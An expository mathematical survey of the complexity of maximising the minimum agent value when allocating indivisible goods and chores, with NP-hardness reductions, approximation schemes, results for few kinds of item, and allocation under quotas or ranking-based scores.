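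When chores cost 1 or 3, the first cost-1 chore in every three does not let an agent take more chores within the same cost limit, while the second and third each allow one more. Cost-1 chores are therefore best assigned in threes, and the exact cover structure returns. Goods worth 1 or 3 avoid this because every good is worth at least 1 to everyone, and goods worth 1 can fill any gap. A chore that costs an agent 3 does not fit in a gap of 1 or 2, so only chores that cost that agent 1 can fill it.

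Allowing a cost of 0 as well does not make these cases harder. Any chore that has cost 0 for some agent can go to that agent, and the remaining chores form an instance with only the two positive costs.

### Goods and chores together

When items can have positive or negative values, the optimum may be zero or negative, in which case an approximation factor loses its usual meaning. For this reason, Fitzsimmons and colleagues consider only exact algorithms and NP-hardness in the mixed case.

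Suppose first that the values are −p, 0 and c, with p and c positive. If somebody values an item at c, it can go to such an agent without loss to anyone. If nobody values it at c but somebody values it at 0, it can go to that agent. The remaining items are universal chores, which cost everyone p. An agent with g goods can take on

(cg − T)/p, rounded down,

universal chores and still have at least T. The problem is to spread the goods so that these capacities cover all the universal chores.

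If p = 1, each good offsets exactly c chores, whoever holds it, so spreading the goods evenly loses no value. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that first finds a leximin allocation of the goods, then gives each chore in turn to the agent with the highest value at that point. The resulting allocation is leximin for the whole instance.

An even spread can fail if p = 2. Suppose two agents each value each of two goods at 3 and each of three chores at −2. If each agent gets one good, one takes one chore and the other takes two, leaving them with 1 and −1. If one agent instead takes both goods and all three chores, both agents have 0.

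Fitzsimmons and colleagues left the case −2, 0 and odd c open, but conjectured that it has an efficient algorithm. Vu and colleagues confirmed this in October 2026 by turning the rounding into a question of parity. If there are G goods, the total capacity for chores is

½ (cG − nT − w),

where w is the number of agents whose number of goods is odd when T is even, or even when T is odd. Everything except w is fixed, so the task is to give each agent enough goods to reach T while making w as small as possible. In the example, T = 0, and the even spread gives both agents an odd number of goods. This makes w = 2 and the capacity 2, while giving both goods to one agent makes w = 0 and the capacity 3.

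Their algorithm finds the best assignment as a maximum-weight perfect matching in a graph. Each agent has one point for each good it values at c. A good's partner in the matching shows who receives it. The agent's unused points pair with spare points, whose supply is just small enough to guarantee the agent the goods it needs. Leftover spare points pair with each other, and if one remains, it must use an edge of weight −1. These penalties add up to w. The algorithm also works if agents have different values of c, and if a chore is worth −1 to some agents and −2 to others.

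For p ≥ 3 with p and c coprime, the problem is NP-hard even without items worth 0. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* reduces from p-dimensional matching, with one agent for each set and one item for each element. An agent values an element's item at c if its set contains that element, and at −p otherwise. There are also ck chores that every agent values at −p, where k is the number of sets in a perfect matching. The threshold is 0. Given a perfect matching, each agent whose set is in it takes its p element items, worth pc, and c chores, worth −pc, while the other agents take nothing. The total value is never above 0, so in any solution every agent has exactly 0. An agent with h element items and l chores then has ch = pl, and since p and c are coprime, h is 0 or p.

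### Two negative values or two positive ones

The satisfiability reduction for three non-negative values still proves hardness when the values are a < 0 < b < c. Fitzsimmons and colleagues also list every case a < b < 0 < c as NP-hard, but their proof does not hold for −2, −1 and 1. For these values, it relies on a reduction for −2 and 1, in which the two agents for each variable should share |a| − 2 special items so that one of them has to take part. When a = −2 there are no such items, so both agents can receive nothing, and everyone can reach the threshold of 0 whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

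The problem can be solved in polynomial time when every value is −2, −1 or 1. An item is a good if some agent values it at 1, and a chore otherwise. We build a graph with a vertex for every item. Two goods are joined if some agent values both at 1, and a good is joined to a chore if some agent values the good at 1 and the chore at −1. Two joined goods can offset any chore, and a good joined to a chore can offset that chore. Every agent can get a total value of at least 0 exactly when the graph has a matching with at least as many edges as there are chores. For a threshold T below 0, we add |T| goods for each agent that only that agent values at 1. For a positive T, the matching must first reserve T goods for each agent.

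The table gives the classification for additive values after dividing out common factors.

| Values | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, c | polynomial | *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* |
| −2, 0, c, with c odd | polynomial | Vu and colleagues |
| −p, 0, c, with p ≥ 3 | NP-hard | *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* |
| −2, −1, 1 | polynomial | matching argument above |
| all other a < b < 0 < c | NP-hard | Fitzsimmons and colleagues |
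| a < 0 < b < c | NP-hard | Fitzsimmons and colleagues |

### Order neutrality

The boundary between easy and hard cases changes again if an item's value depends on what else the agent holds. Suppose that valuations have diminishing returns, as matroid-rank valuations do, and that adding an item to a bundle always changes the bundle's value by −1, 0 or c. Fitzsimmons and colleagues show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for every c ≥ 2, but is NP-hard for c = 1. This is surprising because the problem is polynomial for c = 1 too when values are additive.

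The difference comes from a property called order neutrality. Add the items of a bundle one at a time and list the increments. A valuation is order-neutral if every order gives the same list, apart from its arrangement. Swapping two neighbouring items in the order changes only their own two increments, and the sum of the two stays the same. For c ≥ 2, the possible sums are

−2, −1, 0, c − 1, c and 2c.

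These sums are all different, so each one determines the two increments, and the swap leaves the list unchanged. Such swaps can produce any order, so the valuation is order-neutral. The argument fails for c = 1, because a sum of 0 can come from 1 and −1 or from 0 and 0.

For example, let x be a paid shift worth 1 and y an errand worth 0 that clashes with it, so that the two together are worth 0. Adding x first gives increments of 1 and −1, and adding y first gives 0 and 0. This clash is impossible when c = 2. If x were worth 2 and y took 1 away from an agent who already had x, the pair would be worth 1, so adding x after y would give an increment of 1, which is not allowed. With c = 2, a harmless item can therefore never become a burden because of a good the agent already holds.

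With an order-neutral valuation, the number of increments equal to c in a bundle is well defined and behaves like a matroid-rank valuation, so transfer paths work. The algorithm in *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* has three phases:

1. Run Yankee Swap to place as many items as possible with increments of at least 0.
2. Use transfer paths to spread the items with increment c as evenly as possible.
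3. Give the remaining items, which now cost everyone 1, one at a time to the agent with the highest value.

In the second phase, a poorly chosen path could turn an item that was worth 0 into a burden. The algorithm prevents this by giving a lower weight to steps in which an agent upgrades an item it already holds at 0 and choosing the path with the lowest total weight.

### Hardness for increments −1, 0 and 1

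The published proof of hardness for c = 1, by Fitzsimmons and colleagues, reduces from exact cover with 3k elements, each in exactly three triples, so there are 3k triples and 3k agents. The 9k items are two copies of each element, k cover items and 2k padding items. The threshold is 1.

Only cover and padding items can add 1 to an agent's utility, and there are exactly as many of them as there are agents. The k agents whose triples form an exact cover take the cover items. Every other agent takes a padding item and one copy of each element in its triple. Each element lies in two triples outside the cover, so this uses up both copies. For the proof to work, an element copy must subtract 1 from the utility of an agent with a cover item and nothing from that of an agent with a padding item.

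No permitted valuation does this. Each of the three element copies must lower the value by 1 when added to the cover item alone, so under diminishing returns it must lower the value by at least 1 when added later. The cover item and three copies are then worth at most −2 together, while the copies alone are worth 0. Adding the cover item last would therefore change the value by −2 or less, but the lowest permitted increment is −1.

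The construction works if each agent has only two element copies that clash with its cover item, since the cover item's increment then falls from 1 to 0 and to −1. We can therefore start from 3-dimensional matching and create

- for each x in t_x triples, one cover item and t_x − 1 padding items,
- for each y or z in s triples, s − 1 copies.

Agent (x, y, z) values the cover and padding items of x at 1. Its first copy of y and its first copy of z each cost 0, or 1 if the agent has the cover item. Every other item costs 1.

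If the instance has a solution, the agents whose triples are in it take cover items, and each other agent takes a padding item, a copy of its y and a copy of its z. Every agent then has value 1. Conversely, if every agent has value at least 1, each holds exactly one item that adds 1 and nothing that lowers its value. Agents with cover items therefore hold no copies. There are k cover items, so the other t − k agents hold padding items and must take all t − k copies of elements of Y and all t − k copies of elements of Z. Each of them must therefore take one copy of its y and one of its z. An element in s triples has s − 1 copies, so exactly one agent whose triple contains it has a cover item. The triples of the agents with cover items therefore form a solution.

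For the earlier triples P = (x1, y1, z1), Q = (x1, y2, z2) and R = (x2, y2, z2), the items are two cover items, one padding item for x1, and one copy each of y2 and z2. P and R each take one cover item, and Q takes the rest.

Vu and colleagues prove a stronger result by reduction from satisfiability. Each variable has a ring of agents and goods, and each agent values the two goods next to it at 1. The agents in a ring must all take the good on the same side, left for true and right for false. Each clause has an item that is no burden to the agents representing its literals, except that it clashes with the good such an agent holds when its literal is false. The optimum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has any finite approximation factor, even when each agent has at most one clashing pair.

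Order neutrality does not make the problem tractable when a burden lowers an agent's value by 2. Vu and colleagues prove that, for odd c, the problem is strongly NP-hard for order-neutral valuations with increments −2, 0 and c, even if all agents except one are additive. They reduce from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has s vertices that are all joined to each other. Each vertex has a pair of items, and parity forces the additive agents to keep both items in a pair or give up both. The remaining agent must collect s pairs, which have their full value only if the corresponding vertices form a clique.

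## Identical agents, few agents and few kinds of item

The reductions from exact cover use small numbers, and the difficulty comes from agents who want overlapping sets of items. The problem can also be hard when all agents agree on the value of each item. The difficulty then comes from dividing large numbers into groups with equal sums, and it depends on the number of agents and the number of different kinds of item.

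### Two identical agents

Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums, is NP-complete. It is the threshold question for two agents when the numbers are the items' values for both agents and T is half their total.

If the numbers are small, we can solve such an instance by going through the items one at a time and listing every total the first agent could have so far. A new item either goes to the second agent, which leaves the first agent's totals as they are, or to the first, which adds its value. For items worth 5, 4, 3 and 2, the list grows as follows:

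| After the item worth | Possible totals for the first agent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 5 |
| 4 | 0, 4, 5, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 12 |
| 2 | 0, every number from 2 to 12, 14 |

The items are worth 14 together and the last row contains 7, so both agents can get 7. The method saves little work here, with 13 totals for 16 allocations, but fifty items worth at most 100 each have more than 10^15 allocations and at most 5,001 totals. An algorithm like this is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the values of the input numbers but not in their number of digits.

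### Any fixed number of agents

The same method works for n agents who value the items differently. Each entry in the list is then a vector with one total for each agent, and each new item turns an entry into n new ones. *Complexity and Approximability of Egalitarian and Nash Product Social Welfare Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) gives a running time bound on the order of m × R^n, where R is the largest value any agent puts on the whole set of items.

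They turn this algorithm into an FPTAS by shortening the list after every item. For an error of ε, let α = 1 + ε/(2m) and divide the number line into intervals between consecutive powers of α. Two vectors belong to the same class if, for every agent, their totals are both zero or lie in the same interval. The algorithm keeps only one vector from each class.

Each total in a kept vector is at least 1/α times the corresponding total in any vector it replaces. Later items add the same amounts to both, so the ratio cannot get worse until the next shortening, which may cost another factor of α. After m items the loss is at most

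α^m = (1 + ε/(2m))^m ≤ e^(ε/2) ≤ 1 + ε.

The kept vectors are the exact totals of real allocations, so the algorithm can simply return the one with the largest minimum.

The number of intervals is at most about (1 + 2m/ε) × ln R. For 50 items, an error of 10 per cent and R = 10^20, this is about 46,000. With two agents, there are then at most about 2 billion vectors instead of 10^40. With ten agents there might be 10^47, which is why the number of agents has to be fixed.

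*When does a dynamic programming formulation guarantee the existence of an FPTAS?* (Woeginger, 2001) gives general conditions under which a dynamic programming algorithm can be converted into an FPTAS, and derives FPTASs for many scheduling problems.

### Many identical agents

When the number of agents is not fixed, the problem is hard even if the item values are small. The standard proof uses 3-Partition, which is strongly NP-complete. In 3-Partition, the task is to decide whether 3r whole numbers with a total of rS, each strictly between S/4 and S/2, can be split into r triples that each add up to S.

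The reduction creates r identical agents and one item for each number, and the question is whether every agent can get items worth at least S. The items are worth rS in total, so each agent must get exactly S. Any two items are worth less than S and any four are worth more, so each agent must get three. An allocation that meets the threshold is therefore a division of the numbers into triples that each sum to S.

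For r = 2 and S = 20, the numbers 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 split into 6 + 6 + 8 and 6 + 7 + 7. The numbers 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9 also add up to 40, but no triple containing 9 adds up to 20. The best allocation gives one agent 6, 6 and 7 and the other 6, 6 and 9, so the optimum is 19.

Egalitarian allocation among identical agents is therefore strongly NP-hard and has no FPTAS unless P = NP. The pseudo-polynomial algorithm does not contradict this, because its list can contain about R^n vectors and n grows with the input here. The optimum for identical agents also defines the maximin share, a fairness standard that applies even when agents differ.

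### A scheme for identical agents

When agents are identical, one simple rule gives out the items from most to least valuable, each to the agent who has least so far. *Approximation Schemes for Scheduling on Parallel Machines* credits Deuermeyer, Friesen and Langston with proving that this rule has an approximation factor of 4/3. With two agents and items worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, it leaves the agents with 7 and 5, although 3 + 3 and 2 + 2 + 2 would give each of them 6.

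Woeginger's *A polynomial-time approximation scheme for maximizing the minimum machine completion time* (1997) gave the first PTAS for identical agents. For any fixed error, it runs in O(m log n) time. Alon and colleagues later described a scheme that runs in time linear in m and covers many objectives, including egalitarian welfare.

Let L be the total value of the items divided by the number of agents. Nobody can guarantee everyone more than L. If an item is worth at least L, it can therefore go to an agent who gets nothing else, because that agent has enough and any other items it held can only help the rest. We remove the agent and the item, recompute L, and repeat until every item is worth less than L. Some optimal allocation then gives every agent between L/2 and 2L. The scheme continues with a whole number λ, which is larger for a smaller error:

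1. Call an item large if it is worth more than L/λ, and round its value up to a multiple of L/λ².
2. Replace all the small items together by equal packages worth L/λ each, just enough to cover their total value.
3. Find an optimal allocation of the rounded items and the packages.
4. Put the original large items back and fill each agent's packages with actual small items.

Suppose L = 100 and λ = 5. An item worth 33 is large, so its value is rounded up to 36, the next multiple of 4. If the small items are worth 130 in total, they are replaced by seven packages worth 20 each.

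The only possible values are now the 21 multiples of 4 from 20 to 100. Each agent also needs only a limited number of items, because every item and package is worth at least L/λ. At most λ^(4λ) different bundles are therefore worth considering, however many agents and items there are. The algorithm only has to decide how many agents get each bundle. This is an integer program with a fixed number of variables, which Hendrik Lenstra's 1983 algorithm solves in polynomial time.

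Rounding changes an agent's total by at most about 3/λ of its value, and converting back to the original items changes it by at most about 5/λ. By this estimate, an error of 10 per cent needs λ = 80, and 80^320 is about 10^609. The scheme settles how well a polynomial-time algorithm can do in principle, but this bound is of no use in practice.

The small items are grouped into packages because allocating the large items optimally first and then filling the gaps with the small ones can miss the best allocation. Alon and colleagues give an instance in which this approach fails for the sum of squares, and it also fails for the minimum. Three agents share items worth 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6, plus tiny items worth 5 in total. Giving 9 + 9 to one agent, 6 + 6 + 6 to another, and 13 and all the tiny items to the third leaves each with 18. Without the tiny items, the best allocation is 13 + 6, 9 + 6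 and 9 + 6, and adding them afterwards can only raise the smallest total from 15 to 17.5. Splitting the tiny items into smaller ones does not remove this loss.

Nguyen and Elbassioni (2026) report in *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* that Klaus Jansen and Marten Maack found an approximation scheme for any fixed number of agent types, not just for identical agents. Agents of the same type have the same values.

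### Few kinds of item, many copies of each

Two items are of the same kind if each agent values both the same, as with seats in the same course or identical shifts. An instance with few kinds can be described briefly by giving the number of copies of each kind instead of listing every item. A billion copies take ten digits to write down, and a polynomial-time algorithm must then run in time polynomial in the number of digits, so it cannot handle the items one by one.

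Nguyen and Elbassioni proved in October 2026 that maximising egalitarian welfare takes polynomial time with one or two kinds of item and is NP-hard with three, when the number of different agents is unlimited. The best earlier hardness result, by Nguyen, Elbassioni and Jörg Rothe, needed seven kinds.

With one kind of item, each agent needs some minimum number of copies to reach T, as in the flow test. All agents can reach T exactly when these minimums add up to at most the number of copies available.

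### Two kinds: one agent takes the remainder

With two kinds, an agent can usually reach T in many ways, and using fewer copies of one kind means using more of the other. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Two Job Lengths* (McCormick, Smallwood and Spieksma, 2001), motivated by aircraft maintenance scheduling, introduced the method for handling this. It shows how to decide whether a set of machines can finish jobs of two lengths by a deadline, and extends the method to covering problems, in which each machine must reach a minimum. Nguyen and Elbassioni give a direct proof for egalitarian welfare.

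A bundle (x, y) has x copies of the first kind of item and y of the second. Suppose A values the two kinds at 2 and 3, B values them at 3 and 1, and T = 7. The bundles worth at least T to A are the whole-number points with 2x + 3y ≥ 7. Their convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains them, and its lower boundary is a chain of straight edges with corners at (0, 3), (2, 1) and (4, 0). For B, the corners are (0, 7), (2, 1) and (3, 0).

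An algorithm can combine the two chains by starting each agent at the corner that uses the fewest copies of the first kind. It then moves one agent at a time along one edge, always choosing the edge that saves the most copies of the second kind for each extra copy of the first.

| A's bundle | B's bundle | Copies used |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (0, 7) | (0, 10) |
| (0, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |
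| (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (5, 1) |
| (4, 0) | (3, 0) | (7, 0) |

Everyone can reach T exactly when the point given by the available copies lies on or above the line through the points in the last column. The condition is necessary because every allocation that gives everyone at least T combines one point from each agent's region, and no such combination falls below the line.

The condition is also sufficient. If the available copies cover some row of the table, the agents take the bundles in that row and anyone can have what is left. Otherwise the available copies lie between two consecutive rows, which differ in only one agent's bundle. The other agents take their bundles, which are the same in both rows, and this agent takes all the remaining items. The resulting bundle lies on or above the edge between the agent's two corners. Both corners are worth at least T and values are additive, so the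 bundle is also worth at least T.

Suppose there is one copy of the first kind and seven of the second. The point (1, 7) lies on the line between the first two rows, where A has (0, 3) in both. A takes (0, 3), worth 9, and B takes the remaining (1, 4), worth 7. For T = 8 the line runs from (0, 11) to (2, 5), so one copy of the first kind would require eight of the second. The optimum is therefore 7.

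The number of corners grows polynomially with the number of digits in the values, even when the number of sufficient bundles is very large. The algorithm can also move a whole group of identical agents along an edge in one calculation. In the final allocation, at most one group is split between the two ends of its edge, with one member taking the remainder. That group uses at most three different bundles, and every other group uses one.

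With three kinds of item, the boundary consists of flat faces instead of edges. On a face, several agents can be between two corners at once, and giving the remainder to one of them no longer works.

### Three kinds: the reduction from balanced partition

The reduction is from balanced partition, a version of Partition in which both parts must have the same number of elements. Given an even number n of positive whole numbers with an even total, the question is whether some n/2 of them add up to half the total.

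This version is NP-hard because Partition reduces to it. The reduction replaces each of t numbers b by 2b + 1 and adds t ones. Any t of the new numbers add up to t plus twice the sum of the original numbers they replace, so they reach half the new total exactly when those original numbers make up half the old one. Any subset of the original numbers can be brought up to t items by including some of the added ones. For example, 1, 2 and 3 become 3, 5, 7, 1, 1 and 1, and the split into {3} and {1, 2} becomes 7 + 1 + 1 = 3 + 5 + 1.

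Let the balanced partition instance consist of a_1, …, a_n with total 2H, and let M = 6H + 1. There is one agent for each number, and the items have the following prices:

| Kind | Copies | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (n/2)(M + 1) − H | M |
| 2 | (n/2)M − 3H | M + 1 |
| 3 | H | 2M + 3 |

The prices are only a device for the proof. Agent i needs a bundle worth h_i = M(M + 1 − a_i) and values each item at almost exactly its price. An item of kind 1 is worth its price, an item of kind 2 is worth a_i/M² more, and an item of kind 3 is worth (M − 3a_i)/M² less. Dividing each agent's values by h_i gives every agent a threshold of 1, and multiplying by a common denominator then makes all values whole numbers.

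For the source numbers 1 and 1, H = 1 and M = 7. The three kinds of item have 7, 4 and 1 copies and base values 7, 8 and 17. Both agents value the kinds at 7, 8 + 1/49 and 17 − 4/49, and each needs a total value of 49.

A bundle priced below h_i is not enough for agent i, because prices are whole numbers, so the bundle is at least 1 short, and the bonuses on its items of kind 2 add up to less than 1. In the example, a bundle priced at 48 or less contains at most six items of kind 2, whose bonuses total at most 6/49.

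The item prices add up to exactly the total the agents need. In the example, 7 × 7 + 4 × 8 + 17 = 98, which is twice 49. Since each agent i needs a bundle priced at h_i or more, each must get one priced at exactly h_i.

Few bundles have price h_i. The three item prices leave remainders 0, 1 and 3 when divided by M, and h_i is a multiple of M, so any bundle (x, y, z) with price h_i must have y + 3z equal to a multiple of M. If this multiple is 0, the bundle is (M + 1 − a_i, 0, 0). If it is M, the bundle is (z − a_i, M − 3z, z) for some z ≥ a_i. Larger multiples would require a negative number of items of some kind.

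In the example these bundles are (7, 0, 0), (0, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 2), all priced at 49. The small adjustments to the values rule out the last one. In general, a bundle (z − a_i, M − 3z, z) is worth h_i − (z − a_i)/M to agent i, which is enough only if z = a_i. The bundle (1, 1, 2) is worth 49 − 1/7. Each agent is therefore left with two choices:

(M + 1 − a_i, 0, 0) or (0, M − 3a_i, a_i).

Only agents who receive the second bundle use kind 3, and they must use all H copies, so their numbers add up to H. If there are k of them, they use kM − 3H copies of kind 2. There are (n/2)M − 3H copies of that kind, so k = n/2, and these agents' numbers form one half of a balanced partition. Conversely, if a balanced partition exists, giving the agents in one half the second bundle and everyone else the first uses up all the copies and meets the threshold.

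With the source numbers 1 and 1, one agent takes (7, 0, 0) and the other takes (0, 4, 1). The numbers 1 and 3 cannot be split into two sets with equal sums. They give M = 13, with 12, 7 and 2 copies of the three kinds of item. The first agent must take (13, 0, 0) or (0, 10, 1) and the second must take (11, 0, 0) or (0, 4, 3), but no combination fits within the available copies.

All agents in this construction rank the three kinds of item in the same order, so the problem is hard even when agents agree on which items are better. The hardness relies on large numbers. The values and numbers of copies have roughly as many digits as the numbers in the balanced partition instance, and balanced partition can be solved in polynomial time when its numbers are small. The reduction therefore proves only weak NP-hardness, which does not rule out an FPTAS.

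### Egalitarian welfare compared with other power means

Power means connect the minimum to the other measures of welfare. For agents with values u_1, …, u_n, the power mean of order p is

((u_1^p + … + u_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

For p = 1 the power mean is the average, so maximising it is the same as maximising utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0 it tends to the geometric mean, which ranks allocations the same way as the product of values, and as p falls towards minus infinity it tends to the minimum. For two agents with values 1 and 4, the power mean is 2.5 at p = 1, 2 at p = 0, 1.6 at p = −1 and 1 in the limit as p falls towards minus infinity.

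With identical agents and unlimited kinds of item, all orders below 1 are hard for the same reason. In the 3-Partition reduction the average is always S, and a power mean of order below 1 equals the average only if all values are equal. With few kinds, the order matters:

| Kinds of item | Finite order below 1, except 0 | Product of values (order 0) | Egalitarian welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
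| 2 | NP-hard | open | polynomial |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Nguyen and Elbassioni prove the hardness results for every fixed rational order. With two kinds of item, egalitarian welfare is thus easier to maximise than every power mean of finite order below 1, except possibly the product, for which they leave the question open.

Their proof for two kinds reduces from Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to a given target. It chooses the values so that each agent has two ideal bundles, one with a certain number of copies of the first kind and the other with a single copy of the second. Welfare reaches its upper bound only if every agent gets an ideal bundle, which the available copies allow only if the Subset Sum instance has a solution. Any other bundle lowers welfare slightly. Under the egalitarian objective, however, an agent can take the remaining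 copies as long as it reaches the threshold, and the two-kind algorithm relies on this.

### An FPTAS for any fixed number of kinds

For any fixed number q of kinds, Nguyen and Elbassioni give an FPTAS for egalitarian welfare and for every power mean of fixed rational order. Their algorithm first restricts the number of copies of each kind that an agent can receive to a short list of values, with consecutive values differing by a factor of about 1 + η for a small η. With a billion copies and η = 0.01, the list has about 1,700 values. Rounding an optimal allocation down to values on the list reduces each agent's utility by at most a factor of 1 + η.

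The algorithm then goes through the agents one at a time, as in the case of few agents, but it records how many copies of each kind remain instead of what each agent has. The exact numbers could take too many values, so it rounds the amounts used. For a given kind, let l be the largest number of copies that any one agent gets. Since l is not known in advance, the algorithm tries every possible value. With n agents, it rounds each agent's use of that kind down to a multiple of roughly ηl/n, which means it may hand out up to ηl copies too many. It takes the excess back from an agent who has l copies, and that agent loses only a small fraction of them. If no agent has more than about 1/η copies of a kind, the totals are small and need no rounding.

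A type may also have too many agents for the algorithm to go through them individually. Some optimal allocation then uses at most 2^q different bundles within each type, where q is the number of kinds of item. Suppose that two agents of the same type hold different bundles, and that for every kind their numbers of copies are both even or both odd. Each can then take half of the combined bundle, which contains a whole number of copies of every kind, without lowering the smaller of their two values. Repeating this leaves at most one bundle for each of the 2^q patterns of odd and even numbers. The algorithm divides each type into blocks whose sizes are powers of two and gives all members of a block the same bundle.

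If the number of agent types and the number of kinds of item are both fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an optimal allocation, however many agents and copies of each item there are. Nguyen and Elbassioni derive this from a theorem on integer programming by Michel Goemans and Thomas Rothvoß.

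## Other definitions of the worst-off agent

So far, an agent's welfare has been the sum of its values for the items it holds, and any division of the items has been allowed. Changing either rule can make an easy case hard or a hard case easy. For instance, the problem is hard when goods are worth 3 or 4, but easy if every agent must also receive the same number of goods.

### Exactly k items each

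Suppose there are kn items and each of the n agents must receive exactly k of them. A conference that gives each reviewer the same number of papers faces this problem, and conflicts of interest may rule out some reviewer-paper pairs. Ruling out a pair has the same effect as setting its value to 0 if there is no quota, but not if there is one, because an agent can fill its quota with items it values at 0 but not with forbidden items.

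Ferraioli and colleagues give an example with k = 2. Agent 1 may take only items 1 and 2, which it values at 10 and 1. Agent 2 may take only items 2, 3 and 4, which it values at 10, 1 and 1. The only permissible division gives {1, 2} to agent 1 and {3, 4} to agent 2, so agent 2 gets a value of 2. If the agents could also take the items they are barred from, at a value of 0, then agent 1 could take {1, 3} and agent 2 could take {2, 4}, and each would get a value of at least 10.

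Bottleneck matching solves the case k = 1. For every k ≥ 2, Ferraioli and colleagues prove the problem strongly NP-complete by reduction from a numerical matching problem. An instance of the matching problem has two cards for each number from 1 to n, and n people with targets a_1, …, a_n between 1 and 2n that add up to n(n + 1), the total of the cards. The task is to decide whether each person i can receive two cards that add up to a_i.

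The problem is usually stated in an equivalent form, which asks for two permutations f and g of the numbers 1 to n with f(i) + g(i) = a_i. We can get the permutations from the cards by drawing each number as a point and each person as a line joining the numbers on their two cards. Two line ends meet at every point, so the lines form closed loops. If we go round each loop in one direction, f(i) is the number where person i's line starts and g(i) is the number where it ends.

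The reduction for k = 2 has one agent for each target and one item for each card. Agent i values a card with the number j at

2n + 2j − a_i,

so two cards with the numbers j and j′ are worth 4n + 2(j + j′ − a_i). With T = 4n, an agent reaches the threshold exactly when its cards add up to at least its target. The cards and the targets have the same total, so an agent above its target would leave another below. Everyone therefore reaches T exactly when every pair of cards meets its target precisely.

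For n = 3 and the targets 3, 4 and 5, T is 12 and the values are as follows:

| | Each card 1 | Each card 2 | Each card 3 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 and 2 |
| Target 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 and 3 |
| Target 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 and 3 |

When n = 4 and the targets are 2, 3, 7 and 8, there is no solution, because reaching 2 uses both cards numbered 1 and reaching 3 requires another.

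For larger k, the construction adds k − 2 items per agent, each worth 8n to everyone, and raises T by 8n(k − 2). An agent with only k − 3 of these items would need three cards worth at least 12n together, but any three cards are worth less than that. Everyone must therefore hold exactly k − 2 of the added items and two cards.

The construction for k = 2 also proves that the problem without the quota is strongly NP-hard when there are twice as many items as agents. No card is worth more than 4n − 1 to anyone, so all n agents can reach 4n only if each gets exactly two of the 2n cards. In *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods*, Aziz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2015) prove strong NP-completeness for every m ≥ 2n by a similar reduction.

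### Quotas with two or three values

If each agent values every item at a or b, with a < b, the quota makes the problem solvable in polynomial time for every k. An agent with k items reaches T exactly when at most l of them are worth a, where l depends only on a, b, k and T. The hardness proof for the values 3 and 4 relies on exchanging three items worth 4 for four items worth 3, which a quota prevents because it fixes the number of items each agent receives.

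Ferraioli and colleagues find the allocation by matroid intersection over the permissible agent-item pairs. One matroid consists of the sets with at most k pairs per agent, at most l of them low, and the other of the sets in which no item appears twice. Everyone can reach T exactly when some set of kn pairs belongs to both, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds the largest common set. A maximum-flow computation also works if each agent's low items pass through an extra node of capacity l. Trying every l from 0 to k gives the optimum.

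The same method gives a factor of k for arbitrary values. For a given w, the first matroid allows each agent at most k items in total and at most k − 1 items worth less than w. A set of kn agent–item pairs that is independent in both matroids then gives everyone k items, at least one of them worth w or more. The algorithm takes the largest w for which such a set exists. In an optimal allocation, each agent's k items are together worth at least the optimum, so at least one of them is worth at least 1/k of it. The algorithm's w is therefore also at least 1/k of the optimum.

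Three values a < b < c make the problem hard again. Using a reduction from 3-dimensional matching like the one for the values 0, 1 and 2, Ferraioli and colleagues prove that for k = 2 no polynomial-time algorithm has a factor below

min(2b, a + c) / (a + b)

unless P = NP. For k = 2 they also reach this bound. Their algorithm solves three instances with two values each and keeps the best result:

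1. Treat items worth c as if they were worth b.
2. Treat items worth b as if they were worth a.
3. Exclude all items worth a.

Whenever the optimum is above 2a, everyone can hold at least one item worth b or c, so solving the first instance guarantees everyone at least a + b. If the optimum is above min(2b, a + c), solving the second or the third instance finds it exactly. Otherwise the optimum is at most min(2b, a + c), so the approximation factor is min(2b, a + c)/(a + b). This is 2 for the values 0, 1 and 2, and 6/5 for 2, 3 and 4.

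For larger k the bounds differ, because the lower bound never exceeds 2 while the algorithm's factor can be as large as k when a = 0 and c ≥ 2b. Ferraioli and colleagues show that no method that only tests candidate thresholds one after another can achieve a better factor in that case.

### Values derived from rankings

People often find it easier to rank items than to assign them numerical values. A scoring rule turns rankings into additive values by giving each position a fixed score, the same for every agent. Baumeister, Bouveret and colleagues (2017), in *Positional Scoring-Based Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, classify the complexity of the egalitarian problem for four such rules.

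| Rule | Scores from first to last place | Egalitarian problem |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the top s items | 1 for the first s, then 0 | polynomial, by network flow |
| Borda | m, m − 1, …, 1 | NP-hard |
| Lexicographic | 2^(m−1), …, 4, 2, 1 | NP-hard, factor 2 achievable |
| Quasi-indifference | 1 + (m − 1)ε, …, 1 + ε, 1, for a tiny ε | NP-hard |

Each agent's ranking of the items determines its Borda scores, so a hardness proof can vary only the rankings. Take an instance of exact cover with 3k elements and t triples, and suppose for now that 3k − 4 = 2(t − k). The reduction has one agent for each triple, one item for each element and 2(t − k) filler items. Every agent ranks the fillers first, all in the same order, then the three items in its triple, then the other elements. With 6k − 4 items in total, the fillers score from 6k − 4 down to 3k + 1, and the three items in the triple score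 3k, 3k − 1 and 3k − 2. The threshold is T = 9k − 3.

The three items of a triple are worth exactly T in total. The best and worst fillers together are also worth exactly T, as are the second best and second worst, and so on. If an exact cover exists, its k agents take their triples and each of the other t − k agents takes one of these pairs of fillers.

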